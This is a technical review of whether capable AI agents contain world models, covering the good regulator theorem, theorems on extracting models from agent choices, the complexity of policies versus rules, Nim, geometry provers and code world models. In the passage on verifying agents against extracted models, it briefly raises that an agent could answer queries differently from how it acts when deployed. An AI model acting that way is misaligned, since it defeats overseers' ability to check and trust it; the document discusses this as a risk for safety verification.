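Tegmark and Omohundro both co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which favours world models and lists their 2023 proposal, *Provably Safe Systems*, as a central example of its own programme. *Provably Safe Systems* also assumes that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define which actions are allowed. It would even let a black-box AI recommend actions, as long as each recommendation came with a proof that it was safe. The paper describes its approach as the only path to controllable AI, but that claim is about proof, and extracting a policy is one of several ways to get something provable.

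## The view that a capable policy already contains a world model

On a third view, a policy and a world model are not fully separate, although people who argue for extracting the first or building the second assume that someone could have either without the other. The argument is that an agent that can reach many different goals, some of them many steps away, must have learned how its world works, because otherwise it would fail at some of them. A complete account of its policy would then include a world model, even if nobody set out to write one.

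### The good regulator theorem

The idea is older than modern machine learning. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove it for regulators, which are things that keep outcomes steady despite disturbances, such as a thermostat or the part of a cow's brain that controls its blood temperature. They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to keep its owner alive successfully and efficiently.

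In their set-up, the state of the system and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. The state could be the weather, the action a heater setting and the outcome the temperature of a room. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. (A heater that holds a room at exactly 40 degrees all year therefore counts as perfect.)

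To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator picks at random between two settings in cold weather, and that these lead to different temperatures. Shifting some probability from the rarer temperature to the more common one would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. Any settings an optimal regulator uses in the same weather must therefore lead to the same temperature, and dropping all but one of them doesn't change the outcomes. The simplest optimal regulator assigns a single setting to each kind of weather. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model of the system because it maps the system's states to actions.

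Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than the title of their paper suggests. They concede that some optimal regulators are not models, and say only that these are "unnecessarily complex". *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem therefore doesn't cover every good regulator.

The bigger problem is that Conant and Ashby's definition of a model requires very little. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem only shows that the policy is deterministic, and that such a policy could choose the same action in every state. If closing a shutter keeps a room at 20 degrees in all weather, the simplest optimal regulator always closes the shutter. This regulator counts as a model of the weather under their definition, but nobody could learn anything about the weather from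 it. Even a thermostat that responds differently to each kind of weather doesn't show what would have happened under another setting, which is what a world model is for.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) says that the original paper on the theorem may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". It argues that the paper's claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that the theorem's definition of an internal model covers systems that don't use one, so the theorem is not evidence that agents need one.

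Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable situations that the agent and its environment never leave once in it. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. For example, an observer could say that a thermostat always "believes" the room is between 18 and 22 degrees. The theorem is sound, but it gives no reason to expect a good regulator to contain a useful world model.

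### Offering the agent a choice

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a much stronger result about more capable agents. They show how to use the agent's choices alone to approximate a world model, by which they mean the probability of each next state given the current state and the action.

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action, and they never change. There are at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other, possibly after many attempts.

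Given the history so far and a goal, the policy deterministically returns one action. A goal can be a state to reach, a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent must also be competent. For every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

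As an example of the method, a robot stands in front of a sprung door that opens on 90 per cent of pushes and then swings shut. A researcher who doesn't know this figure asks the robot to choose between two goals for its next ten pushes. Before it starts, the robot presses a green button if it will try to make the door open at most k times, or a red button if it will try for more than k. The buttons only show which goal it has chosen.

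With k = 8, the red goal is better, because the door has a 74 per cent chance of opening more than eight times. With k = 9, the green goal is better, with a 65 per cent chance of success. A perfect agent therefore switches from red to green at nine openings in ten, which gives the researcher an estimate of 0.9. The researcher only needs the robot's first action for each k, so the robot never has to push the door. The same procedure works for any other state, action and outcome.

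An imperfect agent may switch in a slightly different place, because it can pick the worse goal when the two are almost equally likely to succeed. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Ten pushes need a goal of depth 21, because each push counts as two sub-goals and the button as one. For the door, with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most √(0.18 / (20 × 0.9)), which is 0.1. A thousand pushes need a depth of 2,001 and lower the maximum error to 0.01, so a hundred times as many pushes reduce it tenfold. Even an agent with a high failure rate has to encode an accurate model if that rate doesn't rise on deep enough goals.

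### What the bound is worth

For a perfect agent, this bound equals the standard error a researcher would get by pushing the door the same number of times and counting. (Richens and colleagues also give a sharper bound for nearly perfect agents and deep goals.) Extraction is therefore most useful where experiments are dangerous or expensive. But someone has to know that the agent is competent, and its failure rate is defined relative to the best possible agent. Without a world model, the natural way to check is to run the agent on the goals, which means pushing the door anyway.

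The bound is least helpful for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand attempts, the bound at depth 2,001 is about 0.001, as large as the probability itself. Reducing the bound to a tenth of the probability takes about 111,000 attempts, or a depth of about 222,000. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent may not have to learn about unlikely transitions at all. This is a serious limitation for safety because many specifications concern accidents that people expect to be rare.

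The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other also rules out irreversible events, such as the death of a hospital patient. The method relies on queries about repeated attempts, so it is unclear how it could recover the probability of an event that can happen only once.

### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps. The table shows the average error in the probabilities the method recovered, for goals of different maximum depth.

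| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities when the agent did well on average. This is encouraging, since real agents are also likely to fail completely at some tasks.

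But the experiment doesn't test whether ordinary neural networks contain world models, because these agents had one by design. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to work out which goal was more likely to succeed. The method used only the agents' choices, but the agents based those choices directly on the estimates it was meant to recover.

The remaining error probably came from the agents' own models rather than the extraction method. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action, an agent saw each combination about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03, close to the lowest error in the table. The experiment is good evidence that the extraction method works, but a test on agents trained without an explicit model would be more informative.

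### Agents that act at random or cannot see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. ARIA funded the work, which is entirely theoretical.

Cifuentes's bound applies even if the agent chooses its actions at random, as long as its failure rate is below one half. Without this limit, an agent could toss a coin between the red and green buttons every time. It would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and a researcher could learn nothing about the door from its choices. Below the limit, the researcher looks for the point at which the agent starts to favour the green button. The guarantee is weaker than for a deterministic agent. For the door and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.27 for ten pushes and 0.014 for a thousand.

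The other extension covers agents that see only part of the state, and even an agent that can't tell any two states apart. This is possible because the goals still refer to the true states and set no time limit. After pressing a button, the agent can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough by chance. It needs knowledge of the door only for the first choice, and it may achieve the goal without ever detecting it.

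Cifuentes acknowledges that much depends on this. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that always observed the same thing could be optimal without encoding anything about the world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. Real tasks usually have deadlines, and people often judge success by what they or the agent can observe, so the extension is weaker than it sounds.

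Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original method uses goals that cover every order in which the door could open at most k times, and there can be hundreds of these even with ten pushes. Cifuentes uses choices between just two sequences, such as the door failing to open on one push or opening on r pushes in a row. A perfect agent prefers 21 openings in a row to one failure, but prefers one failure to 22 openings in a row, so the probability that the door opens is between about 0.897 and 0.901. Richens and colleagues used similar goals in their experiments. Cifuentes proves that, for deterministic agents with failure rates below one half, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

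### What the method does not recover

These theorems show that someone could calculate the transition probabilities from the policy's behaviour, but not where a network stores them or whether it uses them to plan. A table listing the right first action for every goal would meet the theorems' conditions without planning. Researchers have found separate evidence of planning inside some trained networks. Extracting the probabilities doesn't make the network's inner workings any easier to understand, but the method works even when a company keeps the weights private.

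The method also does not supply the list of states. To ask about the door, the researcher has to know that "the door is open" is a state worth asking about and express it as a goal the agent accepts. For a hospital, choosing those states may be much of the work of building a world model.

The number of questions grows quickly too. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and each takes several questions. Even if each of the 180 numbers in Kohler and colleagues' description of Seaquest could take only two values, the game would have more than 10^54 states. Any practical method would need a more compact description of the world than a table of every transition.

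The recovered probabilities also leave out some causal relationships. If a patient's fever and rash always appear together, for example, the transition probabilities can be the same whether the fever causes the rash or the rash causes the fever, and an agent can pursue its goals without distinguishing the two. Richens and colleagues contrast this with Richens and Everitt's earlier proof that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. A safety case that has to cover such changes would need that causal model.

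### Narrow controllers and general agents

Richens and colleagues prove that the argument fails for agents that only pursue goals for the next step. Such an agent has to pick the best action, but it doesn't need to know how likely that action is to work. Any choices it makes are consistent with a world in which all actions have the same effect, and the probabilities in that world could be anything.

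An agent with a single long-term goal can also act optimally without its policy revealing how its world works. Zhu describes the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems in which the next state depends linearly on the current state s and the action a. Suppose the controller minimizes the long-run average of s² + a², which means keeping the state near zero without acting too strongly. If the next state is s + a plus random noise, the best rule is a = −0.618s. If the next state is instead 1.449s + 2a plus noise, the best rule is the same. Because the rule is optimal over a long horizon in both worlds, nobody could work out from it which world the controller was built for.

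A second goal can distinguish the two worlds. If that goal puts no penalty on actions, the best rule is a = −s in the first world and a = −0.725s in the second. So an agent that can pursue either goal when instructed must encode something that distinguishes the worlds. Richens and colleagues make the general point that determining how an environment works requires the agent's policy for several goals.

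A narrow controller's policy need not contain a world model, so for these controllers there is a choice between the two. You can read a thermostat's rule without knowing the equations for heat loss, and the gaze heuristic works without an estimate of gravity. Writing out such a policy in full doesn't produce a world model, so anyone whose safety proof needs one still has to find it separately.

For an agent that can pursue many distant goals, the choice between an interpretable world model and an interpretable policy is partly a false one. A readable version of its policy that works for all those goals has to include the dynamics in some form to reproduce the agent's choices. For example, the door robot's policy could be written as a long table of which button to press for each k and each number of pushes. It could also be written as the number 0.9 and a few lines of code that compare two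 probabilities, which is a world model with a simple planner. A person rewriting the policy could use the second form, though the theorem doesn't show that the network itself is organised that way.

Richens and colleagues see this as encouraging for approaches that verify an agent against a world model. If agents become capable in domains that people can't yet model, people could extract a model from those agents.

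However, extracting the world model from the agent is risky if a verifier will use that model to check the same agent. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is competent only by the standards of its own beliefs, the method recovers those beliefs, including any that are false. A verifier using that model might then approve a plan because of the same false belief that led the agent to propose it. An agent could also answer the questions differently from how it acts when deployed. People would therefore have to test the extracted model against independent data, especially on rare and irreversible outcomes, where the theorem's guarantee is weakest.

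## Whether a good policy is more complex than the rules of its world

Dalrymple and colleagues use chess to argue that rules can be simpler than good play. Their argument depends on what "simpler" means. If it means having a shorter description, a good policy can't be much more complex than the rules.

### A perfect chess program that is too slow to use

We define the complexity of a policy or a world model as the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that computes it. The world model here includes the goal, so for each state and action it returns the reward and the probability of each next state. We also assume that the task has finitely many states and always ends within a fixed number of steps.

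A planner can be written that accepts any such world model as input. Starting from the current state, it goes through every possible sequence of actions and states to the end of the task. It then works backwards, picking the action with the highest expected reward at each point. (In a game, it assumes that the opponent always makes the best reply.) This planner is the same in every domain and fits on a page.

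The planner and the world model together take in a state and return an optimal action, which makes them an optimal policy. The shortest optimal policy therefore can't be longer than the two combined:

length of shortest optimal policy ≤ length of world model + length of planner

By this measure, a good policy can be far simpler than the rules of its world, but at most a page more complex. "Always close the shutter" can be optimal in a building whose physics takes thousands of lines to describe, and the gaze heuristic is much shorter than a model of a ball's flight.

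Chess meets the assumptions, because a game is drawn once each player has made 75 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. A perfect chess program therefore needs to be only about a page longer than the rules, and one can prove without running it that no other program does better against best play. But the program might have to examine 10^40 positions before its first move, which would take more than 10^23 years at a billion positions per second. Although its code is easy to follow, it isn't interpretable in the sense that a safety proof needs, because nobody can predict its moves without doing the same search.

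The chess argument is therefore about policies that have to answer quickly. Strong chess programs keep the rules and a planner, and many add a neural network to save time. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes how this works in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network identifies promising moves and estimates who is winning, so the search can skip most moves and stop long before the end of the game. The rules and the search take little code, so nearly all of the program's complexity is in the network.

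The network saves time but loses some accuracy. Zhou and Riis show a position in which White can force checkmate in five moves. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same type, hadn't found the checkmate after examining more than a million positions, because its network directed the search elsewhere. According to Zhou and Riis, a traditional chess engine would typically find it almost instantly.

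### What changes when the policy has to be fast

Computer scientists can study how large a fast policy has to be by writing it as a Boolean circuit, which computes its output from a string of bits using AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the circuit takes.

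The class AC⁰ contains every function that circuits can compute with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows only polynomially (like n² or n³, not 2ⁿ). Adding two numbers is in AC⁰, but parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones) and majority (whether more than half of the bits are ones) are not. A larger class, TC⁰, also allows gates that compute majority, which make parity easy to compute.

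*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) compares the complexity of a world's rules with that of its optimal value function, the total reward an agent can expect from a given state if it acts optimally. In the simplest example, the state is a string of bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent collects reward when every bit is zero. These rules are in AC⁰. But flipping two bits never changes whether the number of ones is odd, so the agent can reach the reward only from a string with an even number of ones. A circuit for the value function therefore has to compute parity, which no AC⁰ circuit can do.

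It is still easy to act well. The optimal policy flips two ones if there are two, and leaves a string of zeros unchanged by choosing the same bit twice. A circuit in AC⁰ can compute this policy because it only has to find the first two ones.

The same is true of the larger family of worlds in the paper's main theorem. In these worlds, a pointer moves along a string, and the agent can flip the bit under the pointer or move on, with a reward for matching a target string. The value depends on how many bits are wrong, which no circuit in AC⁰ can count. But when every flip is allowed, the best policy is to flip the bit if it is wrong and otherwise move on, and Zhu and colleagues write this policy out in their proof. Their theorem is about agents that compute values, so it doesn't support the claim that good policies are complex.

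Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a gap in complexity between rules and policies. They build a world around 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", all of which must be true at once. Checking a given choice of values is easy, but finding one that works is apparently hard. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Hardly anyone expects such an algorithm to exist.

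The world works as follows.

1. The state consists of a formula, a value for each of its n variables, and a step counter. Every variable starts as false.
2. The agent's first action is either to try or to give up.
3. If it tries, its next n actions set the variables one at a time.
4. At the end, it gets a reward of 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. If it gave up at the start, it gets 0.5.

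A circuit in AC⁰ can compute the rules. Each step changes at most one variable and the counter, and calculating the reward only requires putting the values into the formula and checking each clause. But the best first action is to try when some choice of values makes the formula true, and to give up when none does. A policy that always gets this action right therefore solves 3-SAT. With 100 variables, checking every choice of values could take about 10^30 attempts.

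Feng and Zhong extend this to neural networks with a fixed number of layers and a size that grows polynomially. Such networks can represent the rules of this world but not its optimal policy, assuming that NP-complete problems lie outside TC⁰, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The result also covers transformers, the networks behind large language models. The same is true of worlds based on other NP-complete problems, such as packing a knapsack.

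This is good theoretical support for the chess argument, but it has limits. The optimal policy still has a short description, as the bound requires. It tests every choice of values and tries if one works. This is hard to compute quickly only because the policy has to handle every formula. For one fixed formula, n + 1 bits are enough to act optimally from the start, one for whether to try and n for the values. An agent that runs a power grid falls between these two cases, since it deals with one set of cables but many patterns of demand.

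The theorem also concerns optimal policies, but a safe policy doesn't have to be optimal. In this world, "always give up" guarantees at least half of the best possible reward. If the safety specification requires only that the agent never end with nothing, a one-line proof shows that this policy meets it.

Feng and Zhong also describe worlds in which the optimal policy is as easy to compute as the rules. The state contains a logic circuit, each action computes one gate, and the agent gets a reward if the final output is 1. The value is hard to compute, but the agent can choose its next gate without predicting the output, so both the rules and the optimal policy are in AC⁰.

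### How the measure affects the answer

Kefan Dong and others published a related result for continuous states in 2020. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. A graph of the rules consists of a few straight lines, but a graph of the optimal value function needs exponentially many.

A simpler example shows how a policy can also need many pieces. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 doubles at every step and drops its whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. Before the first step, an agent has to bet on whether the number will be at least one half after ten steps. The rule's graph has two straight pieces, but the correct bet alternates between yes and no over 2,048 intervals. A small network learning these intervals from examples would probably do badly. Yet the policy can be written in one line, because the agent should bet yes exactly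 when the eleventh binary digit is 1. The policy is therefore about a thousand times more complex than the rule when measured in pieces, but no more complex when measured in lines of code.

### Typical worlds

These proofs show that some worlds have simple rules and a complex policy, but not how common such worlds are. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a randomly chosen world would have the gap they describe between rules and values.

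If every possible set of rules is equally likely, a good policy is almost certainly less complex than the rules. In a world with 1,000 states and 4 actions, where taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state, the rules list a next state for each of 4,000 state-action pairs. At about 10 bits each, that takes about 40,000 bits, and most such lists have no regularities that would shorten them. A policy lists one of four actions for each state, which takes at most 2,000 bits. The rules of a typical world of this kind are therefore about twenty times as long as its optimal policy.

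The chess argument relies on the fact that real domains aren't random. The rules of chess are short because the same ones apply in every position. The argument is therefore most plausible where a few regularities govern everything that happens, as in physics and board games. It is less plausible where much of the world consists of particular facts, such as what equipment each hospital ward has, and a good policy can ignore most of them.

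Feng and Zhong acknowledge that their ordering fails in some worlds. They mention worlds with complicated rules and no reward, where any policy is optimal, and suggest that such cases may be "pathological". That is reasonable for worlds without rewards, but the ordering also fails for catching a ball, an ordinary task whose policy is simpler than its physics.

Both papers include experiments with MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers use to train virtual robots. Zhu and colleagues found that small networks approximated the rules and rewards of five robots more accurately than the value function, but they didn't measure policies. Feng and Zhong measured policies on four robots, including a humanoid and a running cheetah. They trained an agent on each robot and recorded between 30,000 and 300,000 steps of its behaviour. Then they trained networks of several sizes to predict the next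 state, the reward, the agent's action and the value, and divided each error by how much the quantity normally varies. In every setting, the errors were smallest for the rules and rewards, larger for the policy and largest for the value.

The ordering is consistent, but it is only modest evidence about interpretability, since people may be unable to read even a small network that approximates something accurately. A robot's state also changes little between two steps, so a network can predict much of the next state by copying the current one, but it has no such shortcut for predicting the action. The "optimal policy" was the behaviour of a trained network, including any quirks that don't help the robot, and a policy without them might perform as well and be easier to fit. MuJoCo's worlds follow equations that people wrote down, so these experiments can't show what happens in domains where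 nobody knows the rules.

### A game with a one-line winning policy

Some games have short rules and a winning policy that is just as short and is fast to compute. In one such game, two players start with 21 stones and take turns removing one, two or three, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The winning policy is to leave the opponent a multiple of four. The first player takes one stone, which leaves 20, and then answers each of the opponent's moves by taking enough stones to make four between them. If the opponent takes one, for example, the first player takes three. The number left after each of the first player's turns therefore falls by four until it reaches zero, so the first player always takes the last stone.

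This is a complete proof that the policy wins, and anyone can follow it. The proof uses the rules of the game, which are a world model, but no search.

The policy isn't obvious from the rules, though, and a small change to the rules can alter it completely. If the players may take one, three or four stones, the winning policy is to leave a number that has a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by seven. So a short, fast policy can exist without anyone knowing it, and failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

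Nim is a harder game of the same type. There are several heaps, and on each turn a player may take any number of counters from one of them. Again, whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning policy has been known since 1901. A player computes the nim-sum by writing the size of each heap in binary and adding the numbers without carrying, which means putting a 1 in each column that has an odd number of ones. The player wins by making the nim-sum zero with every move.

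For example, suppose the heaps have 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters.

| Heap | In binary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 |
| 3 | 0011 |
| 5 | 0101 |
| 7 | 0111 |
| 9 | 1001 |
| **Nim-sum** | **1001** |

The only winning move is to take the whole heap of nine, because the other four heaps have a nim-sum of zero.

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style networks on Nim to see whether they would learn this. The heaps started with 1, 3, 5 and so on, up to 9, 11 or 13 counters. With five heaps, the network could eventually tell winning positions from losing ones 90 per cent of the time. With six heaps, its accuracy was just over 60 per cent. With seven, it stayed near 50 per cent, and its moves were also close to random.

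Nim is hard for neural networks to learn because every column of the nim-sum is a parity. A good chess player can still guess who is winning when a quarter of the board is covered, so a network that has learned to evaluate only part of a position can still predict the winner better than chance. In Nim, hiding a single heap can remove all information about who is winning. Self-play adds to the difficulty because training labels every position a player faced in a game by whether that player won. Many of these labels are wrong while the players are still weak, and Zhou and Riis cite earlier work in which a modest share of wrong labels was enough to stop networks from learning parity.

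A network can represent the rule, since researchers have built networks with hand-set weights that compute parity perfectly, but training didn't find those weights. The experiment was fairly small and used one type of network. A much larger experiment might succeed, although Zhou and Riis report that adjusting the training settings made little difference.

Nim is therefore a counterexample to the claim that good policies have to be complex, but it doesn't support extracting policies from trained networks. The seven-heap network never learned the nim-sum, so no tool could extract it. The five-heap network would be more misleading, because a decision tree that copied it faithfully would be right in most positions and might convince people that the true policy is a long list of special cases. A person or coding agent writing the policy directly could use the nim-sum and would need only a few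 lines.

Zhou and Riis also distinguish a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which plays correctly in every position. Suppose Nim starts with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the large heap, and no choice after that affects the result. A network can become a champion by memorising this move. Extracting its policy might then give a readable rule that is right at the start but wrong in positions the network never had to handle.

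### Geometry without a neural network

Dalrymple and colleagues' other example is geometry, where the skill lies in choosing which extra points and lines to draw. Geometry provers have improved quickly since 2024, and their results are a better test of the claim than chess.

The main part is a deduction engine, which applies a fixed list of rules to a diagram until it finds nothing new. It also solves equations between angles, lengths and ratios. Researchers often test provers on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, report that their engine alone solves 15 of them, while the others need extra points added to the diagram.

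AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, chooses these points with a language model trained on about 100 million artificial problems. Its developers reported that it solved 25 problems, but Duan and colleagues found that one of the proofs was wrong. The developers' hand-written rules for adding points solved only 18. At the time, the difference looked like good evidence that choosing points well required a complex policy.

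Duan and colleagues then solved 25 of the problems with their own engine by adding points at random. They raised this to 28 with HAGeo, which uses a short list of heuristics and no neural network. HAGeo starts with an accurate numerical diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It picks one of these points at random (or sometimes an arbitrary point), adds it to the diagram and repeats up to six times. Then it runs the engine again. If there is still no proof, it starts over with different points, up to 4,096 times.

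The heuristics fit on half a page, and any geometry student could follow them. They match or outperform some systems with much larger policies. *Euclid-Omni* (2026), for example, describes a prover that uses a 7-billion-parameter language model and solves 22 of the same 30 problems.

But the best networks still do better. Duan and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry2 solves all 30 problems. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that it solves 84 per cent of all the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54 per cent for the original AlphaGeometry.

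The 30 problems are also relatively easy, so Duan and colleagues collected 409 others and graded them from 1 to 7 using ratings from users of a mathematics platform. The table shows the percentage each method solved.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 73 | 79 | 88 | 93 |
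| 3 to 4 | 112 | 39 | 55 | 78 | 83 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 18 | 18 | 41 | 51 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 16 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

Some of HAGeo's improvement over AlphaGeometry comes from its deduction engine, which is about twenty times faster, and not from better points. The comparison with random points is more informative because both methods use the same engine and the same number of attempts. With 2,048 attempts, the heuristics raise the total from 204 problems to 263, so a few readable rules capture a good deal of the skill of choosing points. They capture much less of what the hardest problems require, since HAGeo solves only 2 of the 22 hardest even with 8,192 attempts. Nobody knows whether a short policy exists for the rest.

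These results weaken the geometry example considerably. A simple policy for choosing the points can reach gold-medallist standard, as long as the prover can make thousands of attempts. HAGeo combines a short planner with a short set of rules, much like the perfect chess program, but its page of heuristics makes the search small enough to finish within an hour and a half on a 64-core computer. How complex a policy has to be therefore depends on how much it can search before it has to act. A prover can discard thousands of failed attempts without consequence because it tries them on an exact model. An agent that has to act within a second, or whose model of the world is unreliable, can rely much less on search in place of skill.

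The wrong proof is a reason for caution about the other side of the argument, because it shows that a program can misapply the rules of geometry even though they are short and more than two thousand years old. One step in the proof is valid only if three particular points lie on a line, which AlphaGeometry had not proved. Duan and colleagues suspect that its developers made a mistake when implementing the system.

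## How well world models can be written as code

Language models can now do much of the work of accurately turning short rules into code. They write code world models, which are executable programs that people can read and a planner can search. How well this works depends on whether anyone has already written down the rules, and on how much of the world is random or hidden.

### From a rulebook to a program

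The current approach goes back to WorldCoder, a system that Tang, Key and Ellis published in 2024. Its language model writes a Python program to explain recorded interactions with an environment, then fixes the program where its predictions don't match them.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to two-player games, including games with hidden cards. They gave Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules in English and the records of five games between players who moved at random.

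1. The language model writes a Python program with functions for the legal moves, the next state, what each player can see, the score and the end of the game.
2. Testing software turns each recorded move into tests, which check whether the program allows the move and computes the state, observations and score that followed.
3. When a test fails, the language model gets the program and the error message and writes a new version.
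4. The software keeps the versions in a tree and picks one to repair next, favouring those that pass many tests or have had few repairs. It stops when a version passes every test or the budget of about 500 calls to the language model runs out.

A program could pass these tests just by fitting five particular games, so Lehrach and colleagues tested the finished programs on 10,000 transitions from 100 new games. In these games, each player either moved at random or used a planner with the true rules.

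Both players can see everything in five of their ten games: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, backgammon, a larger tic-tac-toe and a chess variant on a small board. The backgammon programs were right on 99.93 per cent of the new transitions, and the programs for the other four games made no errors. On average, a program took between 2 and 17 calls to the language model. The researchers invented the larger tic-tac-toe and the chess variant for the study, so the language model could not have copied code for them from its training data.

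This experiment is strong evidence that language models can translate a clear rulebook into an accurate program. But the rulebook already existed, as it does for chess, so the language models didn't have to find out how the world behaves.

The tests also came from a correct implementation of each game, which somebody had to write. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, try to test programs without one. They play 100 random games inside each generated program and look for crashes, or for unfinished games with no legal move. They then compare the program with about five short scenarios that another language model wrote from the rules. This catches many errors, but if both language models misread a rule in the same way, the program passes. They used these checks to train a much smaller language model to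 write game programs. Its programs improved, but games with hidden information remained difficult.

### Hidden cards

A card player has to guess what the other players hold. Lehrach and colleagues therefore also ask the language model to write a function that takes everything one player has seen and proposes a complete history of deals and moves. They test the function by replaying the proposed history in the program and checking that it produces what the player saw.

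They trained the programs either on game records that included the hidden cards or on records that contained only what a single player had seen. The table shows the percentage of tests passed on new games.

| Game | Next state, hidden cards in the records | Guessed history, hidden cards in the records | Guessed history, hidden cards left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto (new) | 100 | 99 | 95 |
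| Leduc poker | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Bargaining | 98 | 100 | 67 |
| Hand of War (new) | 98 | 94 | at least 82 |
| Gin rummy | 75 | 54 | 10 |

Gin rummy was the clear failure, as the programs never passed all of their training tests, even after 500 calls. Lehrach and colleagues suspect the cause is the scoring, which has several stages that depend on each other. (Their text gives an accuracy of 79 per cent for the next state, slightly above the figure in their table.) Gin rummy's rules are still short compared with hospital procedures or tax law.

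The failure in Bargaining was less obvious. Programs written without the hidden information passed every training test but failed a third of the tests on new games. Even a perfect score would not have shown that the programs were correct. These tests only compare a program with what one player saw, so it can be wrong about the hidden cards and still pass.

### How the programs play

Lehrach and colleagues combined each program with a planner that simulates 1,000 continuations before every move. They tested this agent mainly against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the same rules and records but chose its moves directly. They report that their agent beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games.

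The agent won many of its games because Gemini tried an illegal move, which meant an automatic forfeit. The software didn't tell players which moves were legal. Gemini forfeited all 200 backgammon games, 189 of 200 games of the chess variant and nearly all the games of gin rummy. These results show that a program is better than the language model at following the rules, but they are weak evidence about strategy, and a newer language model might forfeit less often. Connect Four is better evidence for planning, since the agent won all 200 games and only three were forfeits. In the larger tic-tac-toe it won 182 of 200 games, none by forfeit.

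An opponent that uses the same kind of planner with the true rules is a better test of the world model, because the players then differ mainly in the program. The two players were about even in Connect Four and the chess variant. But in backgammon the agent lost 185 of 200 games, although its programs were 99.93 per cent accurate. Lehrach and colleagues write that neither side clearly won any of these games, which doesn't fit their backgammon figures, and they don't explain the losses. The programs' remaining errors may have mattered a great deal, or something else in the set-up may have differed.

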